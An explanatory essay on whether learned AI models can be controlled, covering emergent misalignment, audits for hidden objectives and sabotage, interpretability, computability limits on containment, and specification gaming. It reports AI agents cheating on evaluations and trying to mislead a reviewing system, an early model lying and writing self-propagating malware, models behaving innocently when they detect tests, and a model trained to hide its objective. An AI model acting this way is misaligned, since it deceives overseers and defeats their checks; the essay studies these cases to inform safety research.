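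The damage was also easy to repair. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misbehaviour to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. However, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice had mostly suppressed the broader misbehaviour and left more of the tendency to write insecure code in place.

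Wang and colleagues found a large part of the cause of emergent misalignment and reversed most of the effect. MIRI's memo claims that engineers can't fix the root of such problems and can only patch them by trial and error, which looks too strong in this case. But Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to reverse. They also had an easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and could reproduce it at will.

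Early warning of misbehaviour may matter more than the ability to repair it. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the models began to misbehave once 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The toxic persona was already more active at 5%, when the models still scored 0% on the test for misbehaviour, so a developer who looked only at the test would have missed the problem.

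Later work supports the idea that training strengthens a character the model already had. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with public parameters. They made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time by strengthening single features, and brought the rate in misbehaving models close to normal by changing features. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination, which suggests that the models learned this character from their training text without anyone intending it.

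In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tried to prevent misalignment instead of correcting it afterward. Before any harmful training, Nadaf found a small group of directions in a 14-billion-parameter model that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one saying exactly the same words. Fine-tuning on bad data normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout training, none of the answers were misaligned. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

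This is impressive but crude, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Three attempts to edit the tendency out of the parameters after training failed. In a separate comparison, Nadaf's models trained on "educational" insecure code misbehaved at least as often as those trained on the ordinary kind, which was not true of Betley and colleagues' models. So researchers can strongly influence this kind of misbehaviour, but they can't yet predict well how much of it a given set of data will cause in a given model.

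### Correcting failures that people can measure

The best recent evidence that people can shape models deliberately comes from an experiment in which AI systems did most of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs), and obeying jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get around a model's training). They assigned five agents to each failure, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to work on a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

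Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and shared the result with the others. They repeated this until progress stopped, for up to 48 hours. The agents saw their scores but not the test questions, and they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

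share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Going from 60% to 80% on a test closes half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on them using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the corresponding root. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't win by improving on two tests and neglecting the third. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

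For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never knew about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in longer conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour. The variety of tests was important, because optimising for a single test did not produce improvements that generalised.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research contributed ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it included some luck.

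In a set of follow-up runs on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed between 23% and 29% of the gap, so a good deal of sycophancy remained.

The researchers then tried something closer to what AI companies do. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a test of all ten failures together, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. That version was trained on only about 2,400 examples.

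All of this applies only to failures that somebody has already identified and found a way to measure, because the agents worked by improving a score. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would last through a lot of further training on other tasks, or whether the methods damaged abilities they hadn't measured.

The agents sometimes cheated, too. The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated the tests, and in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the system that reviewed its plans. None of these became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and another AI system caught them.

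Companies correct their main models in a similar cycle of testing and retraining, and people draw opposite lessons from it. MIRI's memo cites an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-propagating malware. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by someone at Anthropic, says the early versions had the highest rates of deception on record, but that the company got rid of most of it before release. The essay's author had been nervous enough to write an internal memo about the problem, which "didn't age well". Training did produce behaviour that nobody wanted, but for control it matters at least as much that the developers noticed it and greatly reduced it.

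### Do people need to understand a model to control it?

Doctors have long relied on medicines without knowing how they work. Companies sold aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Doctors have used lithium to treat bipolar disorder since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers still disagree about why it helps. Byrnes mentions such drugs in a footnote as one of the few products, besides machine learning systems, whose makers can't explain how they work.

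Doctors still have considerable control over what these drugs do. They know from trials and experience what dose usually works, which side effects to expect, and when to stop. With lithium, they measure the level in the patient's blood because the gap between a useful dose and a toxic one is small. They are using feedback, as a thermostat does, and need only a rough idea of what a change in dose will do. So people can control something without understanding its mechanism.

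Thalidomide shows the risk of using a drug without understanding how it works or testing it adequately. Companies sold it from 1957 as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in thousands of babies before the manufacturers withdrew it, mostly in 1961 and 1962. Nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy, and researchers identified the protein it acts on only in 2010. Knowing the mechanism might have revealed the danger in pregnancy, though adequate tests would have too.

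The example of medicines suggests that people can do without understanding how a product works when their tests resemble real use, harm becomes visible before it is too widespread, and they can withdraw the product. A narrow model can meet these conditions easily. For example, nobody needs to know how a spam filter weighs words if its owner can count its mistakes and switch it off.

A general-purpose model is harder to test the way drugs are tested. Companies release new models every few months, while drug trials usually take years, and people use such a model for far more purposes than any medicine. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. MIRI's memo cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which models did so and behaved innocently, passing tests they would otherwise have failed. If this is common, good results are weaker evidence of what a model will do in use,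 and more tests of the same kind won't help. Inspecting the model's internals is most useful in this case.

### What researchers can read from a model's internals

In 2023 Byrnes wrote that it might take decades to explain why a language model says "apple". Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, guessed in the comments that it would take less than ten years. By 2025 researchers could give partial answers for some prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used a method called circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built a more readable approximation of parts of the model from features like those from a sparse autoencoder, then traced which features affected which others to produce a particular answer.

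When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. To test their interpretation of these features, they replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". When the model wrote rhyming verse, it often selected a rhyme before it began the line. The researchers could make it end the line differently by suppressing the planned word.

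A language model added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the answer and, in parallel, working out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, which it had not used. People who want to know how a model reached an answer therefore can't rely on its own explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The model was far from completely opaque, but researchers understood much less of it than of the modular addition network, where they could account for nearly everything.

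Other laboratories are working on the same problem. According to VandeHei and Allen, Google DeepMind released the largest open set of such tools so far in December 2025. One of its aims is to find where the reasoning a model gives differs from what happens inside it, as with the carried 1.

### Auditing a model for hidden goals

Researchers who can explain some of a model's answers might still miss a bad goal. Marks, the critic of Belrose and Pope, later helped test this at Anthropic. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate.

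The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others, though they had never rewarded it for doing so, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, even by using their flaws. They also trained it not to admit this aim.

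The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data all found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to get the model to reveal the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as an outside customer would, and did not find it. The discussion of Marks's post about the exercise describes one effective technique, which was to have the model narrate about the assistant instead of answering as the assistant.

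The result is encouraging, but the successful teams had a large advantage. The training data included the documents that had taught the model about the flaws, so the teams could search for the source of the flaws. A goal that developed by accident might leave no such documents. The teams also knew there was something to find. Still, the exercise is good evidence that access matters, as Belrose and Pope said, and that people outside a company may be unable to find what insiders can.

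Companies now hand much of this work to AI agents. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on three models they had trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. One person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the harmless models. However, the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate how often the procedure would fail.

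Prompting a model can be a better way to audit it than reading its internals. In other experiments with deliberately altered models, an auditing agent did best when it had additional models write a wide variety of prompts for the model being audited, and interpretability tools helped less. The agent had more trouble with models that had learned their bad behaviour from demonstrations than with those that had learned it from documents, and even more trouble when models had been trained not to admit to it.

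In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger wrote that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned, despite some issues. His remark that auditing was getting really hard came on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and he named interpretability as one source of the new techniques that auditors would need. These statements are compatible because a model can behave well while becoming harder to check. But as checking gets harder, an auditor's failure to find a problem becomes weaker evidence that there isn't one.

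## Does a solution that nobody could predict escape control?

Matthias assumed that people who can't predict what a learning machine will do have too little control over it to be responsible for it. But people are often confident about the result a machine will reach even when they have no idea what steps it will take.

### Predicting the result without the steps

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, gave the example of a friend who drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict each turn, but you still expect to arrive, even if you don't know where in the city the journey starts. This expectation depends on believing that your friend wants you to catch the flight, can plan and drive well enough, and knows the way.

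Yudkowsky's other example was Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. A weak player asked to guess Kasparov's next move can only name the move that looks best, and would name the same move for a lesser grandmaster. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change the guesses about his moves, but it does support the prediction that the game will end in one of the countless positions where he has won.

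Yudkowsky also imagined playing a computer that chose its moves at random, using the probabilities he would give to each of Kasparov's possible moves. His forecast of the next move would be the same for both opponents, but he would expect to beat the computer easily and lose badly to Kasparov. A strange move would probably be a blunder if the computer made it, but if Kasparov made it, it would probably have a point that Yudkowsky had missed.

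One reader objected, in the discussion at *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, that nobody can predict a single coin toss either, though anybody can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads. But coins don't compensate for interference. If somebody turned over fifty of the heads, the other coins would stay as they were, whereas a driver who finds a road closed takes another one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post saw nothing strange about the airport example, because every control system works like that. If a thermostat is set to 20°, you can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

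However, someone can predict a result without controlling it. Kasparov's opponent can predict the result of the game about as well as the passenger can predict arriving at the airport, but will still lose. A team that picked Kasparov to play for it would be much better off, because he would be trying to get the result it wanted. Chin and colleagues' definition of control allows for this, because it counts a set of desired states of the world as a single goal. For the team, that set is all the winning positions, and it doesn't need to care which one Kasparov reaches.

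People don't need to predict a system's steps if they have good reason to believe that it is competent and is aiming at what they want. With a learned model, competence is usually easier to establish than aim. The model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit reward models was competent, but three teams of researchers had to investigate its parameters and training data to discover what it was aiming at.

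### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo had learned from the games of human experts which moves were plausible, then improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. During a game, it used what it had learned to pick out a few promising sequences of moves and searched those for the move most likely to win.

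Google estimated that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making AlphaGo's famous 37th move in the second game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalled that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win the game.

Nobody lost control when AlphaGo made this move. It was legal and served the goal the developers had set, and a mistake would only have lost AlphaGo the game. Human players also make surprising moves. Google estimated that Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was just as improbable, and it helped him win that game.

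The match also shows that results can be harder to predict than Yudkowsky's examples suggest. AlphaGo won four games to one, and Google said the result surprised everyone, including the company. People are confident that Kasparov will win because he has a long record against strong players. AlphaGo had no public record against anyone of Lee's strength, so its developers knew its goal but not whether it was good enough to achieve it.

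If a Go expert had been required to approve each of AlphaGo's moves, the expert might well have rejected move 37. Supervising a system step by step can make its results worse when the supervisor can't judge the steps. The alternative is to judge only the result, which is fine for Go but not for a system that could do serious damage before anyone sees the result.

### Checking an answer instead of predicting it

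Sometimes people can judge a result conclusively before they use it. A good recent example is the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return an equally long list, calculated using only addition and multiplication. For example, this map takes two numbers:

(x, y) → (x, y + x²)

The Jacobian determinant of a map is a number, calculated from the map's slopes, that measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space around a point. Where it isn't zero, nearby inputs always lead to different outputs. In the example, it is 1 × 1 − 0 × 2x, or 1, at every point. Another polynomial map, (x, y) → (x, y − x²), undoes the first. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map when its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

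On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture was false. Monash Lens's *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the announcement as very casual, and reports that Alpöge had found a counterexample using the company's language model Fable 5. It is a map with three inputs, x, y and z, and three outputs:

first output = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

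second output = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third output = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who can multiply fractions can check the important part. Start with the point (0, 0, −1/4). Every term that contains x or y disappears, which leaves the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the three outputs are

−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

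2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also maps to (−1/4, 0, 0). No other map can undo this one, because it would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points.

The last step is to check that the determinant is the same everywhere. Where x and y are both 0, the slopes form a table with the rows (0, 0, 1), (3z, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), whose determinant is −2 whatever z is. At all other points the algebra is longer but routine, and the determinant is still −2.

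Finding the map was far harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the determinant of such a map could have had degree 18. For it to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 across all three outputs. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force.

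People posted computer-checked proofs of the counterexample on the day of the announcement. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the next day, added another in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The paper also extended the result to every number of variables above three. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

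The map was checked before it was explained. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI provided no explanation. They could explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the map, but not the coefficients. Tao's account arrives at the same map, including the coefficients. It starts from the fact that multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, A, B and C, so it can come from A times BC, B times AC, or C times AB. These three pairs are the inputs that give the same output. After small changes to the factors, it is still clear which is which, so the map is reversible close to any one input. To complete the argument, Tao had to show that three freely chosen numbers can describe all the relevant pairs of polynomials. He verified this by calculation but had no completely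 satisfactory geometric explanation.

Mathematicians therefore knew that the counterexample was right before they understood why it worked, and none of them had predicted it. The check works however the map was found. Testing a model on new cases has a similar advantage, since Hoeffding's margin doesn't depend on how the model works. But a test gives only a probable error rate for the model as a whole, while checking the counterexample leaves no reasonable doubt about that particular answer.

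### When a check is good enough

The Jacobian problem was unusually easy to check because mathematicians had agreed for decades on what would count as a counterexample. Someone still had to translate the conjecture correctly into the proof checker's language, since the checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. To guard against this, Ramos and colleagues wrote out what it means for a polynomial map to have a polynomial inverse, and proved that the derivatives in their formal calculation matched the ordinary ones from calculus.

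Few tasks come with such a precise statement of what people want. A patient wants the best treatment and a company wants a good strategy, but neither could write a formula that separates good answers from bad. When somebody does write one, it may leave out part of what they care about.

The check also has to be reliable. If a model writes an essay on economic policy, people can check it only by reading and thinking, and a persuasive mistake may get past them. Software can be checked more reliably. A programmer can run a hundred tests on a function that a model has written, but the function may still fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

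Finally, the check should come before any harm is done. Fable could have proposed a thousand wrong maps without hurting anyone. By contrast, doctors find out whether a treatment works by giving it to the patient, and a company can't take back an email once a customer has read it. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators among the things that can break a control loop, and a check that comes after the damage has the same defect. Checking an answer also doesn't show how a system got it. If an agent had broken into a university's computers to search for the counterexample, the map would be equally correct, and somebody would have had to look at the agent's logs to notice the break-in.

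People can often check a solution before it takes effect. A coding agent can edit a copy of a program, and somebody can review and test the changes before customers use them. If a model proposes a molecule and a chemist can't predict what it will do, the chemist can test it on cells before anyone gives it to a person. Checking first takes time, and it doesn't help with tasks whose value depends on acting immediately, such as trading shares or defending a network during an attack.

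### No program can check every program

Some writers argue that no check on a sufficiently advanced AI system could ever be good enough, because of a limit on what computers can do. In the 1930s Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

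To see why, suppose somebody had written a checker that always gave the right answer. You could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. When given its own text, the contrary program would run forever if the checker's answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever". The checker would be wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

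In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs do. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "fire". We could then use it to find out whether any program T stops on an input I, by writing a new program that runs T on I with T's output suppressed and then prints "fire". The new program prints "fire" exactly when T stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

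The same argument works for any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others don't. You replace printing "fire" with the behaviour of some program that has the property. (If a program that runs forever without doing anything also has the property, you ask about the opposite property instead.) This general result, Rice's theorem, doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 1,000 lines.

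Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, replaced printing "fire" with harming people. They assumed that harm could be defined precisely, and considered a program that runs T on I and then harms people. A checker that could always tell whether a program will harm people could then tell whether T stops. They reasoned that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and would take the state of the world as its input, so no single algorithm could contain it in every case. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* announced the result to the public.

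The proof is sound, but that headline greatly overstates it. The proof has nothing to do with learning. It applies equally to a web browser, which people wrote by hand and which runs whatever scripts a web page contains. Browser makers can't always tell whether a script will stop, but they limit what scripts can reach on the computer, and users can close pages that freeze.

The conclusion also depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. Keeping a machine switched off is easy and prevents it from harming anyone, but it doesn't meet this definition because it also prevents everything useful the machine might have done. They showed that no filter can block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. People who want to be safe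 can still use a filter that errs on the side of blocking.

### Running only what people can check

Suppose a checker may answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and people run only the programs it finds safe. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a checker. It must answer "don't know" about some harmless programs, so people won't run those. This will happen less often if people write programs in a form that is easy to check. For example, if every loop in a program repeats at most a fixed number of times, anyone can see from the program's text that it will stop.

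Engineers already check some programs in this way. Alfonseca and colleagues give train scheduling as an example, but say the method works only for very restricted programs and inputs. They think a superintelligence would be useless under such restrictions, since people would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This may well be right, but it is a judgement about how much freedom a useful machine needs, which computability theory can't settle. They also concede that people can solve the problem approximately, with an error rate as small as they like but never zero.

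A neural network with fixed parameters is easier to check than an arbitrary program. To produce one output, it does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, so the halting problem doesn't come up. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Take a tiny network of this kind that sets the power of a heater from one measurement x between −1 and 2:

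power = 2 × max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose the power must never exceed 5. Nobody could test all of the infinitely many values of x, but each of the two units is either on (above 0) or off (at 0), which leaves four combinations to check. If both are on, x is between 0 and 1, and the power is x + 1, which is at most 2. If only the first is on, x is between 1 and 2, and the power is 2x, which is at most 4. If only the second is on, x is between −1 and 0, and the power is 1 − x, which is at most 2. They can't both be off, because x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1. So the power never exceeds 4 for any measurement in the range.

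With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, so a checker has to rule out large groups of them at once. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. If a network breaks a rule, anyone can confirm it quickly by running the network on the offending input. But nobody knows a method that always finds such an input, or shows that none exists, within a time proportional to some fixed power of the network's size. This result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to check. Katz and colleagues built a tool and tested it on 300-unit networks from a prototype system for preventing drone collisions, proving some properties and finding inputs that violated others.

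A computer can in principle answer many questions about a fixed network over a limited range of inputs, though it may take too long in practice. For a large language model, it is harder to state the question precisely. Nobody has a formula for "never gives dangerous medical advice" as they do for "the power never exceeds 5". The range of inputs is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens.

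### Agents with memory and tools

An agent runs a network repeatedly, with each output affecting the next input. If it can also save notes in a file of unlimited size and read them later, it may be able to carry out calculations of any length, as Turing's idealised computers could. An agent that can write and run its own programs certainly can, if it has enough time and memory. A user could then ask it to run a program T and delete a database afterwards, and whether it ever deletes the database would depend on whether T stops. Even somebody who had checked every possible output of the network couldn't always tell what the agent would eventually do.

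All real computers have limited memory, so none of them can do everything that Turing's could. A deterministic computer with 1,000 bits of memory and no outside input has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. If it hasn't stopped after that many steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will run forever. Running it for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would therefore show whether it ever stops, but no one can wait that long. The practical obstacles to predicting real agents are the amount of calculation required and the new inputs they keep receiving from the outside world.

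People can still limit an agent without predicting what it will do. They can stop it after an hour, or delete its notes at the end of each task. They can also check its tools instead of the agent itself. Suppose an agent can make payments only through a short program that refuses any transfer above £100 and allows five a day. Whatever the agent plans, it can't spend more than £500 a day through that program, and a programmer can verify this by reading a few lines of code.

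This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and only if the agent can't get round the program, for instance by finding the password to the bank account. It also becomes harder as the agent gets more useful. A limit on payments is easy to write, but it is harder to write limits for an agent that negotiates contracts, because it can commit a company to large losses in ordinary sentences.

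### When a small chance of error is too much

Some writers find even a very low error rate unacceptable. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI and can hope only to make it safer, never perfectly safe. He doesn't accept partial safety as safety when humanity's survival is at stake.

His reasoning has some force if a single error could be fatal and the system makes a great many decisions. If each independent decision has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a million decisions is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An error rate that would be excellent for a spam filter could be disastrous here. But if people can notice and repair most errors, the same rate may be tolerable.

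Yampolskiy chooses to consider the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and points out that a solution for this case would also work for the easier ones. But a failure to control a self-improving superintelligence wouldn't show that people can't control a weaker system. He grants this for the simplest case, a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, which he calls "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". He leaves the cases in between, which include all present language models, for future work.

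Yampolskiy also complains that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, even in principle. That is a fair reason for caution, but the lack of a proof that something is possible doesn't make it impossible. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people use "impossible" both for what they have disproved mathematically and for what they can't see any way to do. Yudkowsky used it only in the second sense. Yampolskiy aims for a mathematical kind of impossibility, but much of his argument depends on demanding complete safety, which no complicated machine that acts in the real world can provide.

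*The Control Problem*, an essay subtitled "Unsolved or Unsolvable?", tries to reach a similar conclusion from the limits of feedback. To keep its effects on the world safe, a machine would have to detect them, model them, simulate their consequences, compare those with some standard, and correct whatever is wrong. Each step misses something, and the essay argues that these omissions add up. It is about machinery that maintains and reproduces itself without people. Over time, parts that happen to create good conditions for making more hardware would become more common, and those conditions might be deadly for humans.

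But a control loop doesn't have to catch everything, as the thermostat shows. The essay accepts that all control is incomplete and that what matters is whether people can have as much control as they need. It gives reasons to doubt that they can but, by its own account, no formal reasoning. It also compares safe general AI to a perpetual motion machine, which physicists reject because of well-tested laws about energy. So far nobody has found a comparable law about controlling machines.

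## When does an unexpected solution become a loss of control?

No theorem settles whether people can control a particular learned model, so it makes sense to look at what happens when one does something unexpected. Four questions help to tell a harmless surprise from a loss of control:

1. Was the result what the people in charge wanted?
2. If not, could they notice?
3. Could they correct the system or stop it?
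4. If control failed, at what level did it fail?

Noticing a problem and stopping the system count as control only if people do both in time, which they didn't in Wiener's bottle factory. The fault may lie in the objective people wrote, the behaviour training produced, a plan an agent made while running, or the safeguards and staff around the system. Knowing which of these levels failed helps people decide what to fix.

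An unexpected solution becomes a loss of control when the people in charge don't want the result and can't notice or stop it before it does damage. If they see a bad result coming and correct it, they are exercising control.

### A better score and a worse result

Specification gaming means raising a measured score without doing what people wanted. To see how it happens, suppose a training method chooses between policies, which are rules for deciding what to do. Each policy has a score, which is what the computer measures, and a true value, which is how good people would judge the policy to be if they could consider everything.

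| Policy | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 14 |
| C | 0 | 50 |

If the search can find only A and B, it picks B, which is slightly worse than A. People might never notice the difference. If they use a more powerful search that can find all three, it picks C. The score rises from 14 to 50 and the true value falls from 8 to 0, although the objective is the same. An objective that works tolerably well with a weak search can therefore fail badly with a more powerful one.

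A stronger search doesn't cause this harm when the score matches what people want. AlphaGo's objective did match, so searching more widely helped it find good moves like move 37. A score of 50 where people expected about 14 is a useful warning if somebody looks into it.

The best-known example is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

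DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's behaviour as a problem with reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward along the way instead of only at the end. This makes learning easier but can change which policy is best, for example when targets reappear and give reward again. One way to avoid that is to reward progress and take the reward back when the agent undoes it. For example, the boat could get a point for each section it moved forward and lose a point for each section it moved back. A full circle would then add no points overall, however often the boat repeated it.

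The boat did not do what its developers wanted, but they could see this by watching it, and they could switch it off or change the reward. Their control failed because the reward they chose did not match their goal, and the failure affected only a video game. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI (Rogero, 2026), describes a similar case in ChatGPT, a widely used product. OpenAI tried to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, using a reward model that happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Developers then used some of those answers to train further models, and several versions became fixated on goblins. OpenAI noticed and traced the cause. The solution was unwanted but not very alarming.

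Researchers have long known about such surprises. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, from people who work with programs that copy themselves with small changes and compete, so that the fitter versions survive. The paper sorts the anecdotes into four groups. In the first, the researchers had asked for the wrong thing. In the second, evolution exploited a bug nobody knew about. In the third, it found better solutions than the researchers thought possible, and in the fourth, it arrived at solutions that also exist in nature.

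Many of these surprises were successes by the first test. The collection can't show how often each kind occurs, because the organisers were looking for good stories. It does suggest that researchers usually noticed what had happened, fixed the bug and carried on, which is partly why few of the stories had appeared in print.

### A good score and the wrong goal

Even a correct objective can lead to the wrong behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training, and competently pursues it in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this.

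One of these used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The levels varied in other ways, so the agent couldn't memorise a sequence of moves. It became good at reaching the coin.

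The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward, so the agent learned the one that the training method's inductive bias favoured, which was going right.

The CoinRun agent's failure isn't specification gaming, because the agent was rewarded for getting the coin, which was what the researchers wanted. Once the coin had moved, the agent did badly by that objective, whereas the boat got an excellent score by its own.

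To find out more precisely what the agent had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there, but this one went through it all 114 times it reached it. The critic, the part of the network that estimated how much reward to expect, gave its highest estimates at the wall, whether or not there was a coin. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would therefore have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

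Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for it in the test, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere.

Variety doesn't always work so quickly. In a maze version, an agent learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese had always been. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

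An agent that runs to the right will often bump into the coin by accident, so getting the coin doesn't prove that the agent was trying to. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

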